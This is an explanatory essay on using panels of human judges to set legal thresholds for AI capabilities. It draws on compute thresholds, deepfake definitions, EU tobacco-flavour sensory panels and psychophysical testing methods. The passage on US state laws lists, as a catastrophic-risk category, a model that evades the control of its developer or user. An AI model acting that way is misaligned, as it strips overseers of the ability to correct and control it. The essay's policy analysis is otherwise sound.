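# Using panels of human judges to set regulatory thresholds for AI capabilities

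## Why a rule might rely on human judges

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a rule imposes a duty or a ban on an AI system. Once a system reaches it, the developer may have to publish a safety plan, test the system further, label its output or keep it off the market. The usual methods for determining whether a system has reached the threshold need no human judges. The developer counts the arithmetic operations used to train the system, or scores its answers to a set of questions.

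Some abilities resist this treatment because they exist only in relation to people. A fake video passes as real if viewers take it for real. A chatbot makes beginners more able if beginners get further with it than without it. For qualities like these a regulator can turn to a panel, meaning a group of people chosen and instructed to judge samples under a fixed procedure, and let the panel's result settle the legal question. (Where the quality is usefulness, the people use the system instead of judging samples from it.)

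### How current laws draw the line

Laws in the European Union and three American states start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, if they carry "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The European Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision.

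California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, gives 1 January 2026 as the date the act took effect. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same figure. Both will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and large developers in Illinois have until 2028 to publish their safety frameworks. The European threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train falls under the European presumption but outside the Californian definition.

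Compute is a practical measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins. California's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions every year from 2027 and consider, among other things, how early a developer can know whether the law applies, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria. But it measures what went into a model, and its relation to what the model can do keeps changing as training methods improve. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that the European threshold dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it, although experts and EU governments had urged an update.

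Benchmark scores measure ability more directly. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Article 51 lists "indicators and benchmarks" among the means of evaluating high-impact capabilities but sets no score. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggested a way to arrive at one in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. The study is part of the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* and does not bind the Commission. Its method applies principal components analysis to scores from a varied set of existing benchmarks. This statistical technique compresses many correlated scores into a few underlying numbers. A regulator could then use the resulting measure to identify the most capable models.

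The state laws add a list of dangerous abilities. All three define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of one of these kinds:

- the model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
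- it carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature named the dangerous capabilities and put numbers on the harm, but it set no numerical thresholds for the capabilities themselves. Instead, each large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish how it defines and assesses its own thresholds.

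"Expert-level assistance" is something a person receives. The state laws also exclude information that people could get in substantially similar form from a public source other than an AI model of this kind. So the statutes already include a comparison with what someone could find out anyway, at least for information, but their definitions contain no test for making that comparison.

### Where a benchmark falls short

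A rule against deceiving the public might rely on human judges because detection software and human viewers can disagree about which videos look fake. Suppose a benchmark gives video generators higher scores when the software detects fewer of their clips. One generator leaves a faint regular pattern in the pixels, so the software detects every clip, although viewers notice nothing wrong. Another leaves no pattern, so the software misses all its clips, but viewers can tell they are fake because the people in them blink one eye at a time. The benchmark would rank the second generator higher, even though only the first one's clips deceive people. An engineer could improve the software until its results matched viewers' judgments, but would need to collect those judgments to check the match.

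Usefulness to a novice goes wrong in a different way. Suppose a system answers 95% of the questions in a heating engineers' exam correctly. Someone with a dead boiler and no experience does not type in exam questions. That person describes the wrong part, leaves out the one detail that matters, gets an answer that would be right for a different fault, and has no means of noticing. Or the answer is right, and the same advice was in the manual in the kitchen drawer. Either way the novice has gained nothing from the system, and the exam score is still 95%. (It can also go the other way. A system with a worse score that thinks to ask for the reading on the pressure gauge might get the boiler running.)

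Benchmarks can still be useful for such qualities. A regulator may well find one that predicts what people will perceive or achieve, and running it will be quicker and cheaper than recruiting people. Someone has to keep checking the benchmark against human results, though, because a match on last year's systems is weak evidence that it will match on this year's.

### Perceptual quality and usefulness

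The two examples belong to different families, and the difference affects nearly every later choice.

Perceptual qualities are those that people sense or rate in a sample, such as whether a face looks real, whether a voice sounds natural, or how good a picture is. A rater (one member of a panel) looks or listens and responds, often within seconds. A rule about a perceptual quality is about that response. If viewers cannot tell a fake from authentic footage, the fake is convincing by definition.

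A system can be useful in two ways. It can help people do a task better than they would with a stated alternative such as a search engine, a gain known as uplift. It can also produce work that people who know the field would accept, as a client accepts a report from a contractor. Opinion carries less authority on usefulness than on perceptual qualities, particularly for uplift. People can feel that a system helped them when it slowed them down, so a test of uplift has to measure what they get done and treat their impressions as a supplement. Such a test also needs a comparison group and takes far longer than judging a photograph. Judging whether work is acceptable is closer to a perceptual judgment, since the reviewer examines a finished sample, but the reviewer can be wrong. For example, a contract may look sound to a lawyer and fail in court.

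A system can exceed one capability threshold but not another. A system whose voice no listener would mistake for human may still give instructions that let a novice complete a difficult repair, so a regulator worried about both impersonation and dangerous know-how needs two thresholds and probably two panels.

### What experts and the public made of thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how people who work on AI policy regard the existing methods. Of the 379 experts invited in the autumn of 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), 166 took part. A parallel public consultation with open questions drew 45 participants.

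The experts agreed only weakly (an average of 0.28) that some thresholds should rest on training compute, and this statement divided them more than any other in the survey. They agreed much more firmly (1.20) that compute alone should not decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. Using compute to pick out systems for closer scrutiny averaged 0.68. Respondents from the private sector leaned slightly against it (−0.17), while the rest favoured it (0.79), but this gap is a rough figure because only about 25 respondents came from the private sector. In the consultation, 25 participants called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, 26 said it should complement other thresholds, and three thought it sufficient by itself.

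Capability thresholds scored higher, at 1.13. Schuett and colleagues defined these slightly differently from above, as a level of capability together with the safeguards adequate for it, so the score partly reflects support for safeguards. Respondents wanted separate thresholds for separate capabilities (1.06) and several tiers (0.90). They also agreed that the limits of existing model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and check (1.21).

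Schuett and colleagues asked survey respondents about three possible bases for a capability threshold. Threat models, which are accounts of how a system could lead to harm, scored highest at 1.05. Human uplift studies, the only option that involved testing people, scored 0.61, and deriving the threshold from a tolerable level of risk scored 0.54. This is only mild support for human testing. Respondents' views on thresholds in general support panels more strongly. The most popular statement in the survey was that outside parties should be able to verify a threshold (1.56), and the next was that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). An outside laboratory can run a panel on any system it has access to, without seeing the developer's training records.

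The survey also found support (1.08) for "stakeholder panels", but these are committees of governments, companies, academics and affected people who would decide where to set a threshold, not raters. A regulator could use either kind of panel without the other. Schuett and colleagues also never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have led respondents to assume they were.

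### Certifying the product people use

In *Powering LLM Regulation through Data*, Pasfield (2025), a researcher at the US Census Bureau, made a more direct case for human judgement. Pasfield argued that regulators concerned with consumer protection should certify the experience that reaches the user, such as a mental health coach built on a language model, and use compute only to trigger registration and transparency duties. The underlying model is one component of such a product, and the company's instructions to the model, the data it adds and any further training also change what the user sees. Pasfield compared regulation by compute to a drug regulator examining a medicine's ingredients but not the medicine itself.

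According to Pasfield, general benchmarks are little better, because a good score is less informative about a use the further that use is from the benchmark's data. Human exams do not solve the problem either. Language models had passed the American bar exam and medical licensing exam, but Pasfield had seen nobody propose using those exams to certify a model.

Under the proposed procedure, experts in a field write realistic prompts for one specific use and agree on how a good system should respond to each. They write a rubric, and the certifying body sets a passing standard on it. The body publishes some of the prompts so that companies know what to expect. It keeps a separate test set hidden and continually refreshes it so that the answers do not leak into training data. At first, experts review every submission by hand. Later, an automated judge does most of the reviewing, and human review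 is kept for audits.

Pasfield's proposal is effectively a panel, and it judges usefulness in the sense of work that a competent person would accept. It is unfinished as a method for setting a legal threshold, though Pasfield did not mean to prescribe the details. It does not specify how many experts should review an output, what happens when they disagree, or where the pass mark should be. The automated stage also relies on the software's judgments continuing to match the experts', which is the same difficulty as with the video detector above.

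### The gap in the law, and the order of the work

None of the four laws described here uses a panel to set its threshold. The EU's and California's are now in force, and the other two take effect in January 2027. Neither of the laws in force requires studies with human participants, but the "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" in Article 51 of the EU law could plausibly include them, and a Californian developer may base its own thresholds on human trials.

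Outside AI, human panels already taste olive oil to grade it, sniff diluted air to measure odour, smell tobacco for flavours that the law forbids, and rate the picture quality of broadcasts. People in those fields have had time to discover what goes wrong, and an AI regulator can learn a lot from their experience.

The steps in setting such a threshold have a natural order. Suppose a rule requires a synthetic voice on the telephone to announce itself if callers would take it for a person. The regulator first has to define that quality precisely enough to test, specifying which callers, what kind of line and how long a conversation. The definition then governs the choice of test, since asking listeners whether the voice is a person measures something different from asking them to rate its naturalness out of five. Next the regulator chooses the panel, which matters because audio engineers in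 a quiet room will catch things that ordinary callers miss. Only then can the regulator set the cut-off that turns the panel's result into a legal verdict, because a score can't be interpreted without knowing the test. A score of 60% correct, for example, is ten points above guessing when listeners choose between two answers and thirty-five points above it when they choose among four. The regulator must then defend the cut-off, both in court and against companies that tune their voices to the test, and revise it as the voices improve and callers grow used to them.

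## Turning a legal phrase into a question a panel can answer

A legislature can put "indistinguishable" or "clearly noticeable" into a law without deciding how anyone would check. Before a panel can apply such a term, a regulator has to decide what to ask the raters, what they should compare the sample with, and whether they represent average people, experts, or the people who are easiest to deceive. The statute may answer some of these questions, but someone has to answer the rest later, and those answers can change the verdict on a product even if the law stays the same.

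### Two legal definitions of a fake

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime, under certain conditions, to publish real or fake intimate images of people without their consent. It defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone has made or altered by technological means. The image must also be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual" when "a reasonable person" views it "as a whole".

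The EU's AI Act defines a deep fake more broadly, as an image, recording or video that AI has generated or altered, that resembles real people, objects, places, entities or events, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". With some exceptions, anyone who uses AI to make one must disclose that the content is artificial.

The word "indistinguishable" in the American wording implies a comparison with an authentic picture of the same individual. The European wording doesn't require a comparison, so a clip that anybody could pick out next to genuine footage might still be a deep fake in Europe. For example, someone who has never seen the real town hall can mistake a fake video of it for a real one.

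The definitions also differ on who the viewer is. A "reasonable person" is a legal standard meaning an imagined ordinary person of sound judgement, which excludes both forensic analysts and unusually credulous people. The European "a person" has no such qualification. Taken literally, it requires only one deceived viewer, so almost any fake would count. A regulator would probably interpret the phrase to mean an ordinary viewer, but the wording doesn't require that. The phrase "as a whole" also suggests that raters should watch a clip through rather than pause it to check details such as the number of fingers.

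The penalties may explain some of the difference. A digital forgery can bring two years in prison if it depicts an adult and three if it depicts a child, so Congress had reason to define the offence narrowly, whereas the European definition triggers a duty to label.

Both definitions apply to a single piece of content, but a capability threshold applies to a system that can produce millions. A regulator who borrows either phrase for a threshold must also specify which prompts to give the system, how many clips to collect, and whether to judge the typical clip or the best. If one clip in twenty fools people, the typical clip looks harmless, but the system is good enough for a fraudster who is willing to make twenty and pick the best.

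### Three questions from one phrase

Suppose a regulator takes the American phrase and writes a rule for video generators. Any system whose clips of real people are indistinguishable from authentic footage must add a watermark. The regulator tests one system in three ways, with these invented results:

| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public watch single clips, half of them authentic, and say whether each is real | They call 71% of the authentic clips real, and 70% of the generated ones | Indistinguishable |
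| Members of the public watch an authentic and a generated clip of the same person side by side, and pick the generated one | They are right 82% of the time, when guessing would give 50% | Distinguishable |
| Colleagues of the person shown watch single clips, half of them authentic, and say whether each is real | They call 93% of the authentic clips real, and 45% of the generated ones | Distinguishable |

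The results are compatible. Suppose the system makes everyone's teeth slightly too even. Strangers who see one clip have no reason to notice, but the teeth stand out next to real footage, and colleagues know what the real ones look like. The system therefore needs a watermark if the regulator shows single clips to strangers, but not under either of the other tests.

Each of these tests is a valid interpretation of the phrase. Showing single clips is closest to how people come across video on their phones. The side-by-side test is closest to the literal meaning of "indistinguishable". Colleagues are the right raters if the worry is fraud inside companies, because a fake finance director has to fool staff who know the real one. The regulator can choose between the tests only by considering the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

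Even with the test fixed, the wording of the question can change the result. Asking "Is this clip real?" makes people more suspicious than they would be while scrolling through a feed. A regulator interested in unsuspecting viewers would have to hide the purpose of the test until it was over.

### The EU's ban on flavoured tobacco

The EU has already had to make these choices for cigarettes. Its 2014 Tobacco Products Directive bans cigarettes and rolling tobacco with a "characterising flavour", because flavours mask the harshness of smoke and make it easier to start smoking. The directive defines such a flavour as "a clearly noticeable smell or taste other than one of tobacco" that comes from one or more additives and is noticeable before or during consumption. Its examples are fruit, spice, herbs, alcohol, candy, menthol and vanilla. Menthol cigarettes were exempt until May 2020.

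The ban applies to what people perceive and leaves manufacturers fairly free to choose ingredients. A manufacturer may put menthol in a cigarette provided that nobody clearly notices it, and the directive sets no maximum amount. The definition also does not specify whose perception counts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/786* (2016) created two bodies to apply the definition. The first is an independent advisory panel, whose six members specify the test method, examine the results and give an opinion. The second is a technical group, set up by a contractor, that carries out the smell tests. It consists of sensory assessors chosen for their ability to tell smells apart, two specialists who recruit, train and supervise them, and two chemists.

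A case runs like this:

1. A member state or the Commission refers a suspect product to the advisory panel.
2. If the advisory panel needs data, it asks the technical group for a test. The assessors compare the smell of the product with that of reference products, and the chemists analyse its contents where appropriate.
3. The advisory panel checks that the group followed the rules and that the data are sufficient. If it has doubts, it consults the Commission and can have tests repeated.
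4. The advisory panel sends its opinion within three months, or by another agreed date. The opinion is advice, and the Commission or the member state takes the legal decision.

Working out the method took years. The European Commission approved a method for cigarettes and rolling tobacco in a decision published in 2021. *Commission Decision of 15 December 2023* (2023) replaced that decision and extended the method to heated tobacco. The advisory panel was already giving opinions on suspect products by 2022, according to the conference abstract *Updates from the Independent Advisory Panel on tobacco product flavors* (2022).

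The hardest word to translate was "clearly". According to the European Commission, a research consortium it hired to develop a test started from the fact that ordinary cigarettes have noticeable smells too. Under the consortium's rule, a smell is more than noticeable, and therefore "clearly noticeable", if assessors rate an attribute such as mint significantly higher in the test product than in the reference products.

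This rule gives a laboratory something to calculate, but it changes the meaning of the phrase. In ordinary English, a clearly noticeable smell is a strong one, whereas a statistically significant difference is one that chance would rarely produce, and with enough raters it can be tiny. Suppose 10% of sniffs detect mint in the reference cigarette and 12% detect it in the test product. With 50 independent sniffs of each, that difference could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 of each, the 95% confidence intervals no longer overlap, and the rule would count the mint as "clearly noticeable" although 88% of sniffs missed it. A regulator who adopts this kind of rule also has to fix the panel's size or set a minimum difference.

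### What a trained panel smelled

Members of the consortium tried the approach on 20 products. Krüsemann, Lasschuijt and colleagues (2018), in *Sensory analysis of characterising flavours*, chose 18 assessors from 164 volunteers after testing their sense of smell. The assessors trained twice a week for seven weeks. They agreed on 13 words for what they smelled, including hay, raisin, liquorice and menthol/mint, and practised rating the strength of each on a line from 0 to 100. In the test, the 12 best performers smelled every product three times from bottles wrapped in foil, with the others in reserve.

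Twelve of the products were references: six ordinary cigarettes, two rolling tobaccos, a cigarette without additives and three kinds of tobacco leaf. The researchers knew or suspected that the other eight had a flavour. They grouped all 20 by how similar they smelled, treated the group with most of the references as "tobacco smell", and looked for products that differed significantly from it.

The five products with an obvious flavour all stood out from the references. These were easy cases, since the two menthol cigarettes averaged 91 and 72 for menthol/mint and no reference scored above 10. Three subtler products did not. The researchers had suspected one for its name, one for the flavourings in its ingredient list and one for its brightly coloured pack. Either these products had no added flavour that anyone could smell, or seven weeks of training was too short for the panel to learn to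 detect it. Krüsemann and colleagues recommended a longer period, such as six months.

The reference products caused more problems. Both rolling tobaccos, which their makers sold as unflavoured, smelled so smoky (91 out of 100) that they differed significantly from the rest, so the procedure classed them as having a characterising odour. Krüsemann and colleagues recommended comparing rolling tobacco only with other rolling tobacco. Two of the ordinary cigarettes scored just over 50 for chocolate, which may be because manufacturers commonly add cocoa. When those cigarettes serve as references, the smell of cocoa counts as part of the smell of tobacco, so a new brand with the same amount of cocoa will pass. If the regulator used plain tobacco leaf as the reference instead, the ordinary cigarettes could fail.

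A regulator of video generators would face the same choice. Generated faces may look wrong next to footage from a good camera but normal next to the filtered, compressed clips common on social media. Whoever picks the authentic clips therefore has a lot of control over how strict the rule is.

### What ordinary smokers smelled

The UK kept the EU's definition of a characterising flavour in its own regulations. The government office that regulates tobacco commissioned a test of cigarettes on sale in England in 2021 and 2022, after the menthol ban, and asked for untrained consumers as judges. *Menthol Characterizing Flavors in Cigarettes on Sale in England* (Robson, Kyriakos and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The researchers recruited 50 daily smokers who could identify at least nine of twelve smells on a standard test. They posted them unlit cigarettes in glass vials, with black tape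 over the branding, and guided them through the smelling by video call. They told the smokers that the study was about whether people could smell anything other than tobacco, and did not mention menthol.

There were 16 test cigarettes and four references. Each smoker smelled ten of the 20 products twice, which gave 50 sniffs per product. For every cigarette, the smokers said whether they detected each of 22 smells. A laboratory in the United States measured the menthol in the same products and could reliably quantify as little as 0.2 milligrams per cigarette. Robson and colleagues treated a cigarette as apparently breaking the ban if smokers reported menthol or mint in significantly more sniffs than for the references and the laboratory also found menthol.

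| Products | Sniffs that detected menthol or mint | Menthol per cigarette |
|---|---|---|
| Four that failed both tests | 48–58% | 0.84–1.30 mg |
| Product 7 | 38% | below 0.2 mg |
| Product 10 | 26% | 1.03 mg |
| Product 14 | 26% | 1.36 mg |
| Product 16 | 22% | 0.46 mg |
| The other eight test products | 4–24% | below 0.2 mg |
| Four references | 4–10% | below 0.2 mg |

Four products, all from one manufacturer, failed on both counts. Even with these, smokers detected no mint in roughly half the sniffs, so "clearly noticeable" here meant that about half of a group of smokers noticed the mint, far more often than in a plain cigarette.

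The smell test and the chemical analysis gave conflicting results for four other products. Product 7 smelled minty to significantly more people than the references did, yet the laboratory found no measurable menthol, and Robson and colleagues could not explain why. Product 16 contained menthol, but few people noticed it. Products 10 and 14 are difficult cases for a lawyer because they differed significantly from the references in one statistical analysis but not in another analysis of the same smell-test data. Product 14 also contained more menthol than any of the four products that failed, which illustrates why measuring the ingredient can't replace a smell test.

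Regulators still need chemical analysis, because only part of the definition is about perception. The flavour must also result from an additive, and raters can't determine that by smell. Legal definitions of fakes have the same structure. Viewers can say whether a picture looks authentic, but establishing whether someone made it with software requires other evidence. A regulator should separate the parts of the legal phrase and ask the panel only about the part that people can judge.

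### Trained assessors or ordinary consumers

The two studies can't show which kind of panel is better, since one tested openly flavoured brands and the other tested what was left on the market after a ban. Trained assessors build their own vocabulary, rate how strong a smell is and agree with one another more closely on strength. Untrained consumers cannot reliably come up with a list of smells, so Robson and colleagues gave them one, cut down from 51 attributes that a European expert panel had produced. However, consumers are cheaper, need no upkeep and, most importantly, are the people who buy the product. They were also reasonably steady, giving the same answer about mint on both sniffs 81% of the time.

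Even "ordinary consumers" is too vague an instruction. Zervas, Matsouki and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the intensity of cigarette odors*, had 240 untrained volunteers rate the tobacco smell of 11 unlit cigarettes from 0 to 5. (Zervas chairs the EU's advisory panel.) Non-smokers gave an average of 3.19, ex-smokers 3.00 and smokers 2.83. Women gave slightly higher ratings than men. Age mattered more, with ratings falling by about 0.03 points per year of age, or roughly one point over thirty years. The volunteers rated tobacco itself, not an added flavour, but they would presumably differ on menthol too.

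By that measure the trained Dutch panel was about as sensitive as a panel could be. Its average age was 24, and of its 18 members 15 were women and 15 were non-smokers. The English panel consisted entirely of daily smokers, and Robson and colleagues acknowledged that they may therefore have underestimated some smells. If the main purpose of the ban is to stop young people from starting, what young non-smokers can smell matters most, and a panel of smokers will be too lenient. If the ban is also meant to help smokers quit, what they can smell matters too. In *Poland v. EU* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed a Polish challenge to the menthol ban and said that the attractiveness of such products cannot be assessed by the tastes and habits of one group of consumers alone. The court was explaining why menthol deserved no exemption, not how to recruit a panel, but a regulator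 who tested only one group would have to explain why.

Replacing consumers with sharper raters can make a rule stricter or more lenient, depending on what the rule restricts. It makes a tobacco rule stricter, because the law bans flavours that somebody can detect. But a rule on fakes applies to those that people can't distinguish from the real thing, so better raters mean it catches fewer systems. A company that makes video generators would therefore have reason to prefer forensic analysts to judge its clips.

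Averages cause a different problem for fakes, because they can hide harm to a minority. Suppose a cloned voice deceives 60% of listeners over 80 and 10% of everyone else. In a panel of 1,000 with 100 people over 80, it deceives 150, or 15%. The system would pass if the threshold were 30% of the public, although it fools most of the people whom telephone fraudsters are likely to call. A regulator can fix this by recruiting enough people from the vulnerable group and setting a separate threshold for them. The drawback is that this rule catches more systems, including some that would fool hardly anyone else.

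### Is perception too subjective for the law?

A company that fails such a test can complain that its product is illegal because of how some strangers reacted to it. Legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to know in advance what the law requires, seems to call for a firmer standard.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has given this complaint some support. In *Levola Hengelo* (case C-310/17) in 2018, it rejected a Dutch company's claim to copyright in the taste of a cheese spread. The court reasoned that nobody can identify a taste "with precision and objectivity", because people identify it through sensations that are "subjective and variable". Lexgo's *CJEU doesn't like the taste of copyright* quotes the factors the court had in mind, including the taster's age, food preferences and habits, and the setting. Zervas and colleagues later found much the same about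 age and habits for the smell of cigarettes. Mondaq's *Taste of food product does not qualify for copyright protection* explains that the court also linked the point to legal certainty, because the authorities that protect a work must be able to identify it clearly and precisely.

Yet two years earlier the same court had let the tobacco definition stand. In case C-358/14, Poland argued that "characterising flavour" was so imprecise that member states would apply it differently, and so create the trade barriers the directive was supposed to remove. The Court of Justice of the European Union replied that the directive also provided ways to settle doubts. The Commission could rule on individual products, lay down a uniform procedure, and set maximum levels for an additive once the additive had led to bans in at least three member states. The court thought this better than the lists of permitted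 or prohibited flavourings that Poland preferred, which manufacturers could easily get round. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the court on the case, had written more bluntly in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 23 December 2015* (2015) that imprecise terms in legislation are "in the nature of things".

Poland's defeat doesn't settle whether a panel can apply the phrase. Poland argued that the phrase was vague as part of its challenge to the EU's power to pass the ban, and didn't separately claim that the definition breached legal certainty. The court also ruled on 4 May 2016, two weeks before the Commission set up the advisory panel and years before there was an approved method. It accepted that someone could work out a procedure for applying the phrase, but it hadn't seen one.

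The two judgments can be reconciled. Copyright in a taste would require rivals to avoid something nobody could identify precisely, with no reference or procedure to help them. The tobacco rule requires only a comparison of whether a given group of people detects mint more often in one cigarette than in four others, under stated conditions. Another laboratory can check that result, even though each sniff is subjective. The court said in *Levola Hengelo* that precise identification of a taste was not "currently" possible, which leaves room for better methods. *The Levola Hengelo CJEU decision* (2018), a commentary, questions the court's contrast between subjective tastes and supposedly objective paintings and films.

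When it set up the advisory panel, the European Commission described smell analysis as an established scientific discipline that produces "valid, robust, reliable and reproducible results" for this purpose. But the Commission was vouching for its own method, and a company in court would cite cases like products 10 and 14, where the verdict depended on the choice of statistical analysis. The best defence is to publish the question, the references, the type of rater and the analysis before anyone tests a product. A company can then run the same test itself before it goes to market, which provides most of what legal certainty requires.

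Given their discordant results, Robson and colleagues suggested instead that an outright ban on menthol, other minty flavourings and inessential additives might be clearer for everyone and easier to enforce. They warned that manufacturers may be able to exploit a ban on characterising flavours alone. Germany and Finland already prohibit menthol as an additive, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Menthol Cigarettes*. Banning ingredients would work much less well for fakes. A chemist can find menthol in a cigarette, but no single component makes a video convincing, and a list of forbidden techniques would go out of date even faster than the list of flavourings that the court rejected.

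## Measuring the point at which people can no longer tell the difference

After a regulator has chosen the question, the references and the type of rater, it has to turn the panel's answers into a measurement. Researchers in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how perception depends on the physical stimulus, have worked on this problem since the 1860s. Many of their methods come from experiments with faint lights and quiet tones, but they also suit the example rule from the last section, which requires a video generator to add a watermark if its clips of real people are indistinguishable from authentic footage.

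### A threshold is a point on a curve

Suppose raters see an authentic clip next to a generated one and have to pick the generated one. If the clips last a tenth of a second, the raters can only guess, and they are right half the time. If the clips last a minute, they are nearly always right. In between, the proportion of correct answers climbs gradually. The curve that describes the climb is the psychometric function, which *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives in this form:

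ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

Here x is the level of the stimulus (the length of the clip) and ψ(x) is the proportion of correct answers at that level. The guess rate γ is the score from pure guessing, which is 0.5 with two clips. The lapse rate λ is the rate of mistakes unrelated to the clip, such as pressing the wrong button. F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. One parameter sets where it rises and another sets how steeply.

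If F follows a normal distribution with a mean of 8 seconds and a standard deviation of 4, and nobody lapses, raters get 60% right with clips of 4.6 seconds, 75% with clips of 8 seconds and 90% with clips of 11.4 seconds. A perceptual threshold is the level at which people detect a stimulus at a stated rate, so any of these lengths could be the threshold. The curve has no step where people suddenly start to see the difference. In a test with two clips, researchers often use 75% by convention because it is halfway between the 50% expected from guessing and a perfect score.

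The EU already uses points on such curves as legal limits for lamps. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/2020* (2019) limits both visible flicker from LED lamps and the stroboscopic effect, which can make a waving hand look like several separate hands. A laboratory measures the lamp's light with an instrument and converts the result to a scale for each effect, derived from experiments with people. A value of 1 on either scale is the level that an average observer detects half the time. The limit for flicker is 1. The limit for the stroboscopic effect was initially 0.9 and has been 0.4 since September 2024.

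Perz (2020), who helped develop the stroboscopic scale and worked for the lighting company Signify, objected to the stricter limit in *Setting the stroboscopic visibility threshold*. Perz argued that the limit should be 1, "as per design", and that nobody had validated 0.4. Perz also pointed out that the scale predicts whether people see the effect but does not predict effects on their health.

The design defines what a value of 1 means, but it can't determine how often the law should let people see the effect, or which people. Veitch and Martinsons (2019), in *Visual Perception under Energy-Efficient Light Sources*, tested 85 students, none older than 32, with a rotating disc under lamps with different values. At 1.4, a quarter of them saw the effect in at least seven of eight trials. The student at the 75th percentile saw it in two of eight trials at about 0.9, and in none at 0.4 or below.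 Veitch and Martinsons concluded that any limit rests on three choices that research can inform but not make: how often the effect may occur, what share of the population may experience it, and whether sensitive people deserve priority. A limit at which an average observer sees the effect half the time reflects one set of answers, and the Commission chose a more cautious one.

Lamps can vary along a physical scale, so researchers could work out the curve once and then test lamps with instruments. Nobody has a comparable scale for how convincing a video is. A regulator can instead vary the viewing conditions, such as the length or sharpness of the clip, and find the level at which people start to tell the difference. More often it will fix the conditions and measure a single percentage for each system. The curve still matters, because a company that persuades the regulator to use 4-second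 clips instead of 12-second ones moves the measurement from the top of the curve to near the bottom.

### Choosing which levels to show

If the regulator wants the curve, one way to choose the levels is the method of constant stimuli. The regulator picks a handful of levels in advance and shows each one many times in random order. This gives the whole curve, and another laboratory can repeat the test exactly. But it is wasteful, because raters spend much of their time on clips that are too easy or too hard to judge.

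An adaptive staircase sets the difficulty of each trial from the rater's previous answers, making the next trial harder after a correct answer and easier after a mistake. If a mistake lowers the difficulty by three steps and a correct answer raises it by one, the staircase settles where the rater is right 75% of the time, because the two movements then cancel out on average (0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3). A different ratio of step sizes settles at a different accuracy, so choosing the step sizes also sets the threshold.

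*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) used a staircase to compare early generators of fake faces. Raters saw a face for 500 milliseconds, followed by a scrambled pattern, and said whether the face was real or fake. The exposure then shortened after correct answers and lengthened after wrong ones, within a range of 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, to keep raters at about 75% correct. For the best generator of small faces, the typical exposure averaged 439 milliseconds across raters, and for the next best it averaged 364. The two worst both ended up near the 100-millisecond minimum, so the test could not separate them. When Zhou and colleagues removed the time limit and counted errors instead, they could separate all four, and each rater needed ten minutes rather than an hour.

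More elaborate methods re-estimate the whole curve after each answer and then pick the most informative next level. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, found that about 25 yes/no trials were enough for a reasonable estimate of one person's threshold. They also noted that ordinary staircases show the rater a long run of very similar stimuli, which may change how the rater responds.

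The method of constant stimuli is probably better than a staircase for a legal verdict, because a staircase shows each rater a different sequence of clips, which makes a disputed result harder to re-examine. Staircases are more useful beforehand, when the regulator is deciding which clip lengths to test.

### Three ways to put the question

In a yes/no test, the rater sees one clip and says whether it is fake. This is efficient because, according to Lesmes and colleagues, yes/no estimates of a threshold vary only 25–50% as much as forced-choice estimates from the same number of trials. But the answers also depend on how willing the rater is to say "fake".

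Two-alternative forced choice removes most of that problem. The rater sees an authentic and a generated clip and must pick the generated one, with no "don't know" option. Being suspicious doesn't help a rater, since exactly one of the clips is fake. Raters may still favour the clip on the left or the one shown first, so the fake must appear in each position equally often and in random order. Even then, a strong preference for one position pulls the score towards 50%.

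In a triangle test, the rater gets three samples, two of one kind and one of the other, and picks the odd one out. A rater who guesses has a one in three chance of being right. The food industry uses this test widely, and the International Organization for Standardization's standard (ISO, 2021) covers tests for both difference and similarity. The test's main advantage is that nobody has to know what the difference is. A biscuit maker who changes flour supplier can find out whether customers would notice, without having to guess whether they would notice the texture or the taste. This is less of an advantage for fakes, because the regulator can ask raters which clip is generated.

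Forced choice also has a precedent in an image standard. ISO/IEC (2015) published a procedure for testing "nearly lossless" compression, which makes image files smaller with as little visible damage as possible. Observers take a forced-choice test to establish whether they can tell the compressed image from the original.

### Sensitivity and suspicion

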